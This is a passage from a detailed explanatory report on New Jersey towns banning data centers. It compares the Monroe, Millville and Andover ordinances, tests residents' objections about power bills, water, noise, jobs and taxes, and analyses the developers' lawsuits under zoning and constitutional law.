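Reports disagree about whether Millville's ban covers every data center. The Philadelphia Inquirer writes that the city banned "large-scale" ones, while Carmona describes a complete ban within city limits. The ordinance's wording probably caused the disagreement. In the passage quoted by Jersey Digs' *As AI Booms, New Jersey Communities Are Moving to Ban Massive Data*, the commissioners' reasons concern "large-scale data centers and similar facilities". In another passage, quoted in Business Insider's *New Jersey City at Center of AI Data Center Boom Votes to Ban Them* (2026), they find that building and operating data centers in the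 city would harm public health, safety and welfare, without mentioning size.

The measure is more likely a complete ban, because the conclusion is broader than the reasons and Mayor Dixon also described the measure as applying to any data center. But the commissioners had promised in March to define what they were prohibiting, and that definition could include a size threshold. None of the reports mentions an exemption for server rooms.

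Millville's reasons are closer to the public debate than Monroe's. According to Jersey Digs, Millville's reasons include very high electricity use, excessive water use for cooling, noise, heat and few local jobs for the amount of land used.

### Andover's Ordinance 2026-13

Andover's ordinance prohibits data centers in all zones and repeals the measures that had allowed them, according to the Township Journal (2026). The Township Journal (2026) reported in July that the developer's lawsuit names three earlier ordinances, 2025-15, 2026-08 and 2026-10. The first made data centers a permitted use along Route 206. The second is probably the April height increase, and the third is probably the set of standards that the committee introduced on May 7 but never adopted. That would fit Government Technology's report that the committee planned to repeal two ordinances.

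The extra height is no longer allowed, so the zone's general limit of three stories or 50 feet applies again. The zone still permits warehouses, research laboratories and "flex-space" buildings. A developer might be able to describe a data center as one of these, particularly since the company registered at the airport site specializes in high-performance computing, which many research laboratories use.

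What Andover's ban covers depends on its definition of a data center, which the newspaper does not quote. Andover may have taken the definition from a model ordinance, since the newspaper's description of a measure to "include and designate" data centers as a prohibited use in all zones closely follows the titles of the ANJEC and Pinelands Preservation Alliance models. If the committee adopted the Alliance's model without changes, the ban depends on a building's primary use, so calling the building a laboratory would not exempt it. The ban would also have no separate exemption for server rooms, no clause on earlier approvals and no special penalties.

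Andover Township's 2025 ordinance defined a data center broadly enough to include "a dedicated space within a building" that housed networked servers of the kind organizations use for remote data storage or processing. This definition did little harm while the township permitted data centers, but in a ban it could have covered a server room in a school or doctor's office. Repealing the 2025 ordinance should have removed it.

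The newspaper's reports also omit the ordinance's stated reasons. Mayor Walsh said publicly that the ban was meant to stop the dispute from dividing the township. If the text follows the model, however, the committee's official reasons were water, electricity and the environment. Eight months earlier, the committee had found that data centers in the Route 206 zone were in the public interest.

| | Monroe, O:25-2026 | Millville | Andover, 2026-13 |
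|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All data centers, related uses and functional equivalents, throughout the township | Probably all data centers in the city; reports differ on whether only large ones | Data centers in all zones |
| Exemptions | Server rooms up to 2% of floor area or 2,000 sq ft, whichever is less | Not found | Not found |
| Prior approvals | Give no right to a data center unless the use was already operating | Not found | Repeals earlier ordinances allowing data centers; treatment of individual approvals not found |
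| Penalties | Fines under the township code, court orders and loss of permits; applying can be a violation | Not found | Not found |
| Stated reasons | Scale, noise, equipment, poor fit with surroundings, limited reuse | Power, water, noise, heat, environmental effects, few jobs for the land used | Not found in the ordinance; the mayor cited division in the community |

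## Do the residents' objections hold up?

Residents of Monroe, Millville and Andover raised similar objections. They said a data center would raise electricity bills, use too much water, make noise and bring few jobs. Nobody had published a detailed design for any of the three sites, so the best evidence comes from the regional electricity market and from Vineland, where a large data center was already running.

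### Electricity bills

PJM, which operates the power grid for New Jersey, twelve other states and the District of Columbia, holds capacity auctions to make sure the region will have enough power plants. A winning plant agrees to be available when demand is highest and is paid for that on top of what it earns by selling electricity. In *The Vindicator explains*, Knapp (2026) compares the arrangement to an insurance policy for the grid.

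*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains how demand forecasts affect electricity bills. Utilities tell PJM how much demand they expect, including demand from unbuilt data centers. PJM adds a reserve and tries to buy enough capacity to cover the total, normally three years ahead. It accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted seller the price of the last offer it needs. The companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses pay that price for their customers' share of peak demand, then recover the money through bills.

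Because every plant gets the same price, extra demand also makes existing capacity more expensive. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated this effect by recalculating the auction results without data center demand.

| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Cost added by data centers | Capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | 174% | 1.7% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 82% | 0.7% |
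| 2027 | $333.44 | 66% | 1.0% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 62% | not given |

The first three rows come from Lahvis and colleagues. The 62 percent in the last row follows from Knapp's report that the monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion to data centers. The monitor estimates that data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the total over all four auctions. According to Power Magazine, PJM cautions that customers do not pay the full auction total, because some suppliers own their capacity or buy it under separate contracts.

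The first of these auctions, held in July 2024, set a price that took effect in June 2025, when New Jersey electricity bills rose by roughly 20 percent. *Fool's Gold* (2026), by the progressive research group New Jersey Policy Perspective, calls data centers "the main driver" of the increase, but its footnote cites a report that the Evergreen Collaborative published in April 2025, before the increase took effect. The monitor's calculation is better evidence. If data centers raised the auction's cost by 174 percent, they accounted for about 64 percent of the total, which Bloomberg Government's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025) rounds to two-thirds.

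The capacity price also rose enough to explain most of the increase in bills. In New Jersey it went from $53.60 to $269.92 per megawatt per day, which adds about $79 a year for each kilowatt. A household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand would pay about $20 more a month, a fifth of a $100 bill, if its supplier passed on the whole increase.

Monitoring Analytics (2024) found that PJM's own rules had also raised the cost of the same auction, by 53.9 percent, or $5.1 billion. PJM had not required some plants, such as wind and solar farms, to offer their capacity, and it had left out certain Baltimore-area plants that it was paying to stay open. This percentage cannot be added to the 174 percent because each calculation changes one condition and holds the others constant.

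New power plants were also slow to come online. Inside Climate News' *A 20 Percent Electric Bill Surge Tests New Jersey’s Climate Goals* blames the increase on both data centers and PJM's delays in connecting renewable energy, and NJPP's *Why Are New Jersey’s Electricity Bills Going Up* lists a shortage of new projects as a second cause. With more supply, the same data centers would have raised prices less. NJPP's phrase "main driver" is defensible if it isn't taken to mean the only driver.

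PJM replies that capacity is a fairly small part of a retail bill. PJM (2025) expected its July 2025 auction to raise some customers' bills by 1.5 to 5 percent. But in that auction, the second in the table, the price rose by $59, about a quarter of New Jersey's increase the year before. A quarter of 20 percent is 5 percent, so PJM's estimate is consistent with bills rising much more in June 2025.

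The monitor estimates that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour through the capacity market from January to July 2026, or 9 percent of the wholesale price of power (Utility Dive, 2026). At that rate, a New Jersey household using 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $84 a year, or $7 a month. The true figure is probably higher, because homes use a lot of power at peak times and the estimate leaves out data centers' effect on energy prices and transmission costs.

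Customers may also be paying for data centers that will never be built. NJPP warns that developers often propose one project in several places, so forecasts can count it two or three times. Lahvis and colleagues compared PJM's forecasts for summer 2025 with actual demand. Large new customers used 12 percent less power than forecast in the area served by PSE&G, New Jersey's largest utility, and 12 percent more in Dominion's area in Virginia. In three other areas, none of the forecast demand appeared.

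### Can a town lower its own bills?

A single town's ban is very unlikely to reduce its residents' bills. PJM expects peak demand across the region to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, with the largest increase in a zone covering parts of Illinois, Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky. Even the 1.4 gigawatts that opponents attributed to the Millville campus would be less than 1 percent of the region's current peak. If Andover turns away a developer who then builds in Pennsylvania, Andover's residents will still pay for the additional demand.

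Knapp reports that the latest capacity auction also reached the maximum price of $325 and still left the region about 6.8 gigawatts short of its reliability target. Without a 1.4-gigawatt data center, the shortage would have been about 5.4 gigawatts, and the price would probably still have reached the maximum.

A ban could still spare the area some local costs. NJPP says utilities already charge households for transmission upgrades for data centers. New Jersey also used to pay more for capacity than most of the region, because its power lines limited how much electricity it could import. If that difference returns, a large data center inside the state could again cost New Jersey customers more than one in Ohio. This is a better argument for a state policy than for a municipal ban, since customers well beyond the town would pay the extra cost.

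The monitor recommends requiring new data centers to bring their own new power plants. The monitor found that this would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain data center forecasts on other customers, according to the American Public Power Association, though existing data centers would still affect prices. Such a requirement could therefore address much of the objection about bills, but only if it covered the whole region. Monroe's discarded draft, which favored data centers with their own power, could have covered only one site.

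DataOne had a fairly strong reply to this objection in Vineland. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that its chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, told residents they would not see their electricity bills "going and skyrocketing". According to New Jersey 101.5, the local utility was to supply only about 5 megawatts of the site's power, and DataOne planned to generate most of the rest. One neighbor now suing the company says his household's utility bill has more than doubled since construction began. Even if his account is accurate, it is weak evidence that DataOne caused the increase, because electricity rates do not depend on how close a customer lives to a data center.

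### Water

A data center's water use depends mostly on whether its cooling is evaporative or closed-loop. In an evaporative system, fans blow air through warm water in a cooling tower, and the operator has to replace the water that evaporates. In a closed loop, fans or chillers transfer the heat to the outside air. This saves nearly all of that water but generally takes more electricity, and the outdoor fans can be loud.

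Removing one megawatt of heat continuously by evaporation takes about 3.4 million gallons of water a year, so a 300-megawatt data center cooled entirely this way would need about a billion gallons a year.

The number for Monroe was much smaller. Freiberger, in *Local Democracy vs. Big Tech*, an article on the technology site Gadget Review, wrote that residents had discovered the project there could use 20 million gallons a year. But Hexa had not filed a design for a data center, so nobody had seen what cooling system it would use. Freiberger gives the same number for Vineland later in the article, and an NJ.com story republished as Government Technology's *New Jersey Neighbors Sue Over Humming Noise From Data Center* also gives it as the projection for Vineland's finished campus. The Monroe figure therefore probably came from the Vineland project.

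Twenty million gallons is about 2 percent of what full evaporative cooling would need at Vineland's planned size, which suggests that the site will rely mainly on closed-loop cooling. The water's purpose is unclear, since Beyney said the data center would use none for cooling.

Twenty million gallons a year is about 55,000 gallons a day, roughly what 180 households use at 300 gallons each. Farming can easily use as much. Spread over the 159 acres of the Hexa redevelopment area, that water would provide less than 5 inches of irrigation a year, which vegetables could need in a dry summer.

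The Monroe site lies above the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer, which supplies drinking water to more than a million people in South Jersey, as Zaffarese reported. If each of them uses 80 gallons a day, the Vineland projection is less than a tenth of 1 percent of their total use. Jonathan Duff's warning to Councilman Valentine that a data center would drain the aquifer does not hold up at that level of use.

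The warning is more reasonable for a data center cooled by evaporation. The Pinelands Preservation Alliance's model ordinance gives a figure of 3 to 5 million gallons a day, or 1.1 to 1.8 billion a year, which is realistic for such a data center of about 300 megawatts or somewhat more. That is as much water as 10,000 to 17,000 households use. Pumping this much would not empty the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer, but the aquifer is shallow and feeds the region's streams and wetlands, so wells pumping that much in one place could lower the water table around them.

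NJPP points out that data center companies do not have to publish their water use, which makes their assurances hard to check, and that New Jersey had a drought in 2024 and 2025. Still, design standards could meet the objection about water better than any of the others. A town could protect its water without a ban by requiring closed-loop cooling, limiting the site's yearly and peak-day water use, and requiring the operator to publish meter readings.

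### Noise in Vineland

The noise in Vineland gives residents elsewhere good reason to worry, though courts have not yet decided how much of it the companies are responsible for. The suspected main source is a group of gas generators, each the size of a tractor-trailer. According to Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’*, maintenance logs suggest that DataOne turned on the first in October 2025. Andrew and Stevi Groetsch, who live less than a mile away, have complained about the noise since November. Andrew Groetsch called it constant, and the couple said it woke them at night and disturbed their children's bedtime stories.

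In March 2026, Scott Montgomery posted a video of the hum from his back porch, about half a mile from the site. He told Corin that the hum was often worse at night and said, "It's not construction" (*Residents raise concerns about humming noise near South Jersey data center*, 2026). DataOne officials maintained that any sound came from construction and broke no noise ordinance, according to an April column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the logs are right, generators had been running for five months when Montgomery posted his video, so construction is unlikely to explain all of the noise.

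An official noise measurement would help settle the matter, but little information about one is public. FOX 29's *Residents say humming from New Jersey AI data center in Vineland* confirms that local health officials were investigating. According to a lawsuit by two neighbors, the Cumberland County health department inspected the site on March 10 and issued a notice of violation for noise above 50 decibels between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. News reports cite the lawsuit as their source for the notice and do not give the reading or say where the inspector took it, so the noise may have been barely over the limit or far above it.

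The site probably got louder after that. TechSpot's *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center are now suing Microsoft* (2026) reports that 16 generators were running by October 2025 and 62 by June 2026. The 62 may include generators that were not running, because aerial heat images described by Floodlight appear to show 25 operating in late June and at least 45 in August. If all the generators are equally loud, going from 16 to 45 raises the sound level by about 4.5 decibels and going from 16 to 62 raises it by about 6, and people would notice either increase.

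### What the neighbors allege

Montgomery and another neighbor, Michael Gentile, filed the first federal class action against DataOne in May. Gentile compared the sound to a hovering helicopter and to the fans at an airport. According to the complaint, 1,013 households are within a mile of the data center, and the noise has interfered with the two men's sleep, caused anxiety and reduced property values. Floodlight also mentions a noise suit in state court. That suit and the class action are probably the two earlier suits that TechSpot says named only DataOne.

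On December 2, 2026, three more residents, Jason Hernandez, Amber Ayrer and Sharon Freeman, filed a proposed class action in federal court against DataOne, Nebius and Microsoft. A judge has not yet decided whether the three can represent other residents. Their lawyers think more than 10,000 people living within about three miles could join.

The complaint describes sounds ranging from a high squeal to a rumble that shakes walls and beds. Hernandez says he tried soundproofing his five-year-old daughter's bedroom, but she still cannot sleep. According to EconoTimes' *Families Sue Microsoft Over Alleged Noise at New Jersey Data Center* (2026), the complaint links the vibrations to headaches and nausea and lists hearing loss and heart disease as possible future harms. These medical claims will need much stronger evidence than the claim that the noise keeps people awake.

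The residents' claims include nuisance, negligence, trespass and violations of local noise ordinances, according to Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the law firms bringing the case. The residents want compensation and a court order halting operations unless the companies can run the site without harming the neighborhood. They also allege that someone told Vineland's planning board in 2024 that data centers "almost have no noise to them at all".

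Microsoft may be the hardest defendant to hold responsible, because it neither owns nor runs the site. The complaint alleges, however, that Microsoft took part in decisions about the power supply. Microsoft responded that it expects its suppliers and partners to meet their legal obligations. Nebius and DataOne declined to comment on the case.

### What regulators found

New Jersey's environmental regulators have made a firmer finding, but it concerns air permits. In September 2026 they fined DataOne more than $1 million for running 62 gas generators near homes without a permit, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026). The fine does not prove that the noise was unlawful.

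The state gave DataOne 45 more days to run the generators instead of shutting them down, according to *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026). In November the company asked to keep 58 of them running full-time until its permanent power supply was ready, and regulators are allowing that while they consider the request. In *REVEALED*, Simon (2026) found from public records that the generators had been emitting harmful air pollution for nearly a year by the time of the fine.

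DataOne's best reply is that the generators are temporary. It plans to replace them with fuel cells, which are much quieter. Fuel cells do not burn the gas, so they release far less of the pollution that harms people's lungs and hearts. They would still emit a lot of carbon dioxide. A representative of the manufacturer, Bloom Energy, testified that the fuel cells in Vineland could release more than 2 billion pounds a year.

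Vineland is also unusual because DataOne is the first data center in the state to seek its own power plant. PSE&G was already serving more than 30 large data centers by late 2024, WOBM reported. A data center that gets its electricity from the grid does not need to run generators day and night, though it still has cooling fans and has to test its backup generators. The noise in Vineland therefore comes at least partly from how DataOne chose to power the site.

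In principle, design standards could meet the noise objection. Distance alone would not be enough, because sound that measures 50 decibels half a mile away would be about 64 decibels at 500 feet, the rear yard depth that Monroe's draft required. A town would also need to require quiet equipment, sound walls and constant monitoring, and forbid the operator from starting its computers before the permanent power supply is working.

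Enforcement is the larger problem. At least 45 generators were running five months after the county's alleged notice, and the state let them continue even after ruling that they lacked permits. A small town may reasonably doubt that it could enforce its limits any better against a company with a $17 billion contract to fulfill. If so, its only reliable protection is to refuse the data center.

### Jobs compared with a warehouse

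Monroe and Andover had already approved warehouses on the disputed land, so the fairest comparison is between a data center and a warehouse. Opponents have a strong case on jobs. NJPP uses industry estimates of one job for every 5,000 square feet of data center and one for every 600 square feet of warehouse. At those rates, a building of 1 million square feet, about the size of the data center Hexa proposed, would employ 200 people as a data center and nearly 1,700 as a warehouse. On Andover's 650,000 square feet, the figures would be 130 and nearly 1,100.

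These are rough estimates. The data center rate comes from a 250,000-square-foot building with 50 workers, and a building four times as large may not need four times the staff. Zaffarese gives a range of 25 to 100 workers for a data center, depending on its size. A highly automated warehouse would employ fewer people than average. Even so, a warehouse would probably create several times as many permanent jobs as a data center.

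Supporters can answer that data center jobs are more skilled and that the building may attract other technology companies. NJPP found little support for the second claim. The limited research shows no clear link between data centers and growth in local technology jobs. Most of the employment lasts only as long as construction. A town could ask a developer to train and hire local people, but no design standard would turn a data center into a large employer. A town that mainly wants jobs has good reason to reserve the land for something else.

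### Traffic and tax revenue

The officials who first supported data centers were right about traffic. If the 700 or 800 trucks that Valentine had heard about are a daily total, one would pass about every two minutes. After construction, a data center has few employees and no goods to ship, so it should need far fewer trucks, though some sites may need regular fuel deliveries.

A warehouse can also disturb its neighbors with truck noise at night and harmful diesel exhaust. Zaffarese cites a 2026 Harvard and MIT survey in which more people preferred a warehouse than a data center in their town. That is a good reason for elected officials to hesitate, but it does not show that a warehouse is easier to live beside. Standards can limit truck routes and delivery hours, just as they can limit a data center's noise.

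Tax revenue is harder to compare because the mayor estimated that a data center would bring Andover $5 million a year, but nobody published an estimate for the warehouse. The amount invested in a data center can also overstate its taxable value, because New Jersey towns tax land and buildings but generally cannot tax the computers inside, which are often the most expensive part.

Tax breaks can reduce the benefit further. The Sierra Club says Vineland excused DataOne from paying full property taxes for five years. According to NJPP, the state also offers AI businesses tax credits of up to $250 million if they create at least 100 jobs and meet other conditions. A company that received the maximum for the minimum number of jobs would get $2.5 million per job, though the state had not issued any credits by March 2026.

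A town can protect its revenue by refusing tax breaks or by requiring a minimum annual payment. Whether the objection that a data center will not pay its way holds up therefore depends on the terms of the deal, and a town can wait to see them before deciding. Andover's committee gave up that option by banning data centers before any agreement existed.

No design standard could meet the objection about farmland and rural character, but with warehouses already approved, a ban could not meet it either.

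### Kenilworth's case for a data center

Kenilworth had a better site for a data center than Monroe or Andover. Merck's former campus there covers 108 acres in a built-up area, so CoreWeave's project would not take farmland. Mayor Linda Karlovitch said rezoning had turned the possible financial setback of losing Merck into "a substantial financial opportunity". If the campus would otherwise have stayed largely empty, the case for a data center was much stronger there than on land already approved for a warehouse.

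Karlovitch also answered the main objections, WOBM reported in May. The campus had its own electrical substation, which had run reliably for decades, Karlovitch said. Closed-loop cooling would involve "no water usage or evaporation", and barrier walls and carefully chosen equipment would dampen most of the noise.

Her answer on water is convincing if the system works as described, although even a closed loop needs filling and occasional topping up. Her answer on noise is plausible, but a promise to dampen most of it is weaker than a decibel limit. The substation is a weaker argument. It may reduce the need for new equipment nearby, but it does not generate electricity, so the data center would still add to the demand PJM has to cover. PSE&G also said in 2024 that it would prepare the area's electrical infrastructure for the project, so the existing equipment was apparently not enough.

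Residents who packed borough council meetings doubted that a data center's effects would stay within the old Merck campus. The borough could address some of those doubts by making the mayor's assurances binding, with a cap on water use, a noise limit at the property line and a ban on running generators except for tests and power failures. No condition set by the borough could protect residents from higher regional electricity prices.

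## The developers' lawsuits against Monroe and Andover

Hexa Builders sued Monroe on June 5, 2026, and National Land Developers sued Andover on July 10. New Jersey normally gives challengers 45 days to contest a municipal decision in court. Hexa sued 44 days after Monroe's council voted, and National Land Developers sued 43 days after Andover's committee voted. By early December, no ruling on whether either ban was lawful had become public. As of August, nobody had sued Millville over its ban, according to Hayes.

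### What Hexa is asking for

Hexa first sued in Gloucester County Superior Court, filing a complaint in lieu of prerogative writ, the usual way to ask a New Jersey judge to overturn a municipal decision. The complaint has 20 counts and is more than 100 pages long. Under zoning law, Hexa argues that Monroe exceeded its zoning powers, acted arbitrarily and failed to give proper notice. It also claims that Monroe violated the federal Constitution, including its guarantees of equal protection and free speech. Hexa wants the court to declare the ban unconstitutional, overturn the planning board's finding that the company's application was incomplete, and award the company more than $300 million.

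Every count demands $300 million, McKillop writes, but they all concern the same loss, so Hexa is asking for $300 million in total, not $6 billion. The company's lawyer, Jim Maley, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the figure represents "the loss of the value of the project". It is about 60 times the $5 million the land sold for in 2022. A finished data center can be worth far more than farmland, but Hexa had no tenant for one and no approval to build it. The company still has preliminary approval for two warehouses. If a court awarded damages, it would have to subtract the land's value as a warehouse site and allow for the chance that nobody would ever have built the data center.

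Hexa may rely so heavily on the Constitution because it is seeking money. A developer who wins an ordinary zoning case usually gets a new hearing or a permit, and New Jersey gives public bodies broad immunity from damages over permit decisions. But a federal civil rights statute, 42 U.S.C. § 1983, lets people sue local governments for money when officials violate their constitutional rights, and the New Jersey Civil Rights Act works similarly. Hexa's constitutional claims are therefore its most valuable, though they are also the hardest to win.

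Those claims also allowed Monroe to move the case to federal court in Camden on July 6, where it went to Judge Edward Kiel. On July 28, Todd Gelfand, the lawyer for Monroe's mayor and council, wrote to Kiel asking him to dismiss the suit. In early August, Maley asked Kiel to reject that request and to send most of the state-law claims back to state court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026). Maley said a court first had to decide whether Monroe had broken the land-use laws. "If land use wasn't violated, that will hurt [our] federal claims," he said.

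Monroe also expects a state court to decide the zoning claims. Gelfand told Kiel that if the federal claims fail, the township will ask him to decline to hear the rest of the case. The two sides disagree mainly about whether Hexa's constitutional claims should still be pending when a state judge considers the zoning claims.

### The time-of-application rule

Hexa's best chance of building a data center may be to show that Monroe's ordinances do not apply to its application. Under the time-of-application rule, a New Jersey planning board judges an application by the land-use rules in force on the day the developer submitted it. The rule, N.J.S.A. 40:55D-10.5, is part of the Municipal Land Use Law and took effect in 2011. Before then, boards and courts applied the rules in force when they decided the case, so a town could defeat a project by rezoning the land while the application was pending.

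Hexa submitted its amended application on April 8, 2026. The council adopted the repeal and the townwide ban on April 22, and both took effect on May 13. If the April 8 filing counts as a submission, the planning board has to judge it by the redevelopment plan as it stood that day, when data centers were a permitted use. Hexa would not need to prove the ban invalid, and the ban would still apply to everyone else.

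The old rules stayed in force between the vote and the date the ordinances took effect, so Hexa had until May 12 to complete its application. Monroe's planning board found the application incomplete that evening. The board had taken 34 of the 45 days that state law allows for telling an applicant what is missing, but its finding left Hexa only a few hours to fix the problem.

The New Jersey Supreme Court explained what counts as a submission in *Dunbar Homes v. Zoning Board of Adjustment of Franklin Township* (2018). Dunbar Homes had filed plans for 55 apartments one day before a zoning change took effect, but had left out some of the documents that Franklin required. The court held that the old zoning did not apply to Dunbar's application because a developer must submit the application form along with all the accompanying documents that the municipality's ordinances require.

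Under this test, a court can decide for itself whether the application included the required documents, regardless of the planning board's finding. A board therefore cannot defeat a complete application by wrongly calling it incomplete. But submitting a form on April 8 is not enough for Hexa to claim the old rules.

### The missing Pinelands certificate

Monroe says Hexa's application lacked the Certificate of Filing that state regulations require for a site in the Pinelands. The certificate confirms that the developer has already taken the project to the Pinelands Commission. Hexa argues that it did not need a new certificate because of its earlier warehouse application.

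Hexa's position has some merit. It was amending a plan for the same land, and the data center would have replaced a warehouse of about the same size. Much of what the Commission's staff would check, such as wetlands and the amount of forest to be cleared, might not have changed. But a data center uses far more power than a warehouse and may use far more water, and the water supply is one of the Commission's main concerns. As of March, its staff had not reviewed a data center application anywhere in the region.

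Monroe may also have to show that its own code requires the certificate, because *Dunbar Homes* refers to documents required by ordinance, and the certificate requirement comes from a state regulation. Monroe's code probably includes the same requirement, since municipalities in the Pinelands must make their ordinances consistent with the Commission's rules.

McKillop (2026) writes in *New Jersey Data Centers at a Crossroads* that the certificate could affect seven of Hexa's 20 counts. According to McKillop, Hexa replies that officials improperly changed the standards for reviewing applications to stop the project. Evidence that the board had accepted other developers' amended plans without new certificates would help Hexa a great deal.

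*Dunbar Homes* also gives provisional protection to a developer who asks the board to waive the requirement for a missing document, and the developer keeps it if the board grants the waiver. McKillop advises developers to put waiver requests and objections on the record, which he thinks often helps them more than a federal constitutional theory. It is unclear whether Hexa requested a waiver. Even if it did, Monroe could argue that a local board cannot waive a state requirement.

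In October 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled for the village of Lordstown in a similar dispute. Bristolville 25 Developer had bought land there for four three-story data centers and submitted a draft site plan. An official told the company the next day that a ban was pending, and the village council passed it two weeks later, then replaced it with a moratorium. The court held unanimously that Lordstown did not have to finish reviewing the plan, because Bristolville had not completed the steps required to apply for a zoning permit (Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026)).

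The Lordstown decision interprets Ohio law, so it does not bind New Jersey courts. It supports Monroe's general point that an unfinished filing may not lock in the old rules. But Ohio's rule comes from court decisions about building permits, while New Jersey's statute also protects an application for site plan approval, which comes earlier. Lordstown also relied on a moratorium, which New Jersey law would almost certainly have forbidden.

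A North Carolina judge exempted a developer from Chatham County's one-year moratorium after the company had spent $11 million planning a 750-megawatt project, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The decision does not bind New Jersey courts.

Monroe has two other possible defenses against the time-of-application rule, and both look weak. The first is a clause in the ban saying that earlier approvals give no right to a data center, but a township cannot cancel a protection that state law gives to applicants. The second is the statute's exception for new rules on health and public safety. Monroe could argue that the ban qualifies because of the noise and the fuel stored for generators, but the council's stated reasons were largely about the size of the buildings and how they fit their surroundings. If those reasons counted as health and safety, nearly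 any zoning change would, and the time-of-application rule would protect very few applicants.

Hexa's January approval probably does not help it much, because the board approved warehouses. State law protects a preliminary site plan approval from most zoning changes for three years, but McKillop warns developers that approval for one use does not carry over to another.

If Hexa wins on the application, it will get a review under the 2025 rules. The board could still refuse permission to build, but no longer simply because it did not want a data center there.

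### Notice and fair dealing

Hexa also argues that Monroe failed to give the notice required by two sections of the Municipal Land Use Law. One requires a municipality to notify property owners before it changes the classification or boundaries of a zone. The other requires notice to the county and, for land near the border, to neighboring municipalities. A judge may have to decide whether removing one use from a list changes a zone's classification.

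Notice rules usually bind a town even when the owner already knows what is coming, as Hexa apparently did when it filed its application on the day the council introduced the ban. But the notice argument could also hurt Hexa, because its whole case depends on the 2025 amendment that allowed data centers. If Monroe had to notify owners individually before banning data centers, it probably had to do the same before allowing them, and it is unclear whether it did. The deadline for challenging the 2025 amendment would normally have passed by now.

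Other claims concern fair dealing. New Jersey courts require government to "turn square corners", meaning officials should not use unfair tactics to gain an advantage over the people they deal with. Some facts support Hexa on this point. The council dropped the standards that the company had helped the planning board write, and Mayor Gregory Wolfe promised on March 25 to deny any application for a data center.

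Wolfe's promise is probably Hexa's most useful piece of evidence, but the company would still have to connect it to the planning board, which made the finding on May 12. If the certificate was missing, the board had a lawful reason for its finding, regardless of what the mayor had said.

### Equal treatment with warehouses

Hexa argues that Monroe violated the Fourteenth Amendment by treating its data center worse than warehouses and other large buildings, including some that use a lot of water. It says those buildings would have a similar effect on the environment and the landscape. Hexa makes this equal protection argument in challenging the repeal, the townwide ban and the finding that the application was incomplete.

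The legal test favors Monroe because, in an ordinary zoning dispute, a township needs only a rational basis for treating two uses differently. It does not have to prove that it chose the best policy or that data centers are worse neighbors than warehouses overall. Gelfand argues that Hexa has not identified a similar project that Monroe treated better, and that Hexa's own complaint contains rational reasons for regulating data centers separately. Monroe points to data centers' demands for energy, cooling and utility equipment.

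Hexa can answer that in 2025 Monroe officials considered a data center a less intense use than a warehouse. This is awkward for the township, but it does not prove the two uses are alike. A warehouse generates more truck traffic, while a data center needs far more electricity and backup power, so a council may reasonably change its mind about which differences matter most.

Hexa also accuses officials of animus, or hostility, toward data centers. The US Supreme Court struck down a zoning decision on similar grounds in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), finding that a Texas city had required a special permit for a group home out of prejudice against people with intellectual disabilities. Monroe's residents objected to a kind of building, its generators and its possible effects on their neighborhood. Some of their fears were exaggerated, but their objections are very different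 from prejudice against a group of people.

### Contracts and due process

Hexa says the ban violated the federal and state constitutional protections for contracts. To succeed, Hexa must show that the ban substantially impaired an existing contract, and Gelfand says Hexa has not identified one. The 2025 amendment does not qualify, because a zoning ordinance gives an owner permission under current law and normally does not promise that the law will stay the same.

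A redevelopment agreement could be different, because it is a contract between a municipality and a developer. The second plaintiff is 3043 Williamstown Urban Renewal. New Jersey developers form "urban renewal" companies to qualify for long-term tax exemptions, so Hexa may have had a tax agreement or been planning one. But an agreement that covered only warehouses would not help Hexa, since Monroe still allows it to build warehouses.

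The due process claim is even harder to prove. Federal courts in New Jersey follow the Third Circuit, which held in *United Artists Theatre Circuit v. Township of Warrington* (2003) that officials' conduct in a land-use case must "shock the conscience", and that an improper motive is not enough. Gelfand argues that changing a policy, listening to public opposition and disputing whether an application is complete fall well short of that standard.

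He is probably right. Courts reserve this standard for conduct such as corruption or self-dealing, but Hexa mainly accuses elected officials of giving in to angry voters. If they did so unfairly, Hexa can raise that in its ordinary zoning claims. The *Warrington* rule exists partly to keep federal judges from acting as a board of appeals for local planning decisions.

### Data centers as a medium of expression

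The most unusual claim concerns free speech. Hexa argues that data centers are "a medium of expression" because they carry emails, text messages and social media posts, so Monroe's ban burdens the speech of everyone in the country. According to Janoski, Hexa's lawyers added that a data center "involves computers literally communicating with each other". Maley described the argument as an effort to adapt constitutional law to current technology.

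Hexa could draw some support from a case in nearby Camden County. In *Schad v. Borough of Mount Ephraim* (1981), the US Supreme Court struck down a conviction under a zoning ordinance that excluded all live entertainment from the borough. The court would not let a town ban a whole category of protected expression without a good justification, even if people could find it elsewhere. Monroe's ban is also townwide, so Monroe might not be able to defeat a valid speech claim just by pointing to the roughly 80 data centers elsewhere in New Jersey.

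But the ordinance in *Schad* prohibited performances, which are themselves expression, while Monroe's prohibited a type of building. Ronald Chen, a constitutional law professor at Rutgers, told Janoski that a data center carries communications but is "not generating content." He thinks the claim is unlikely to succeed and expects a court to find that the ban does not regulate what anyone says. Gelfand makes the same argument for the township.

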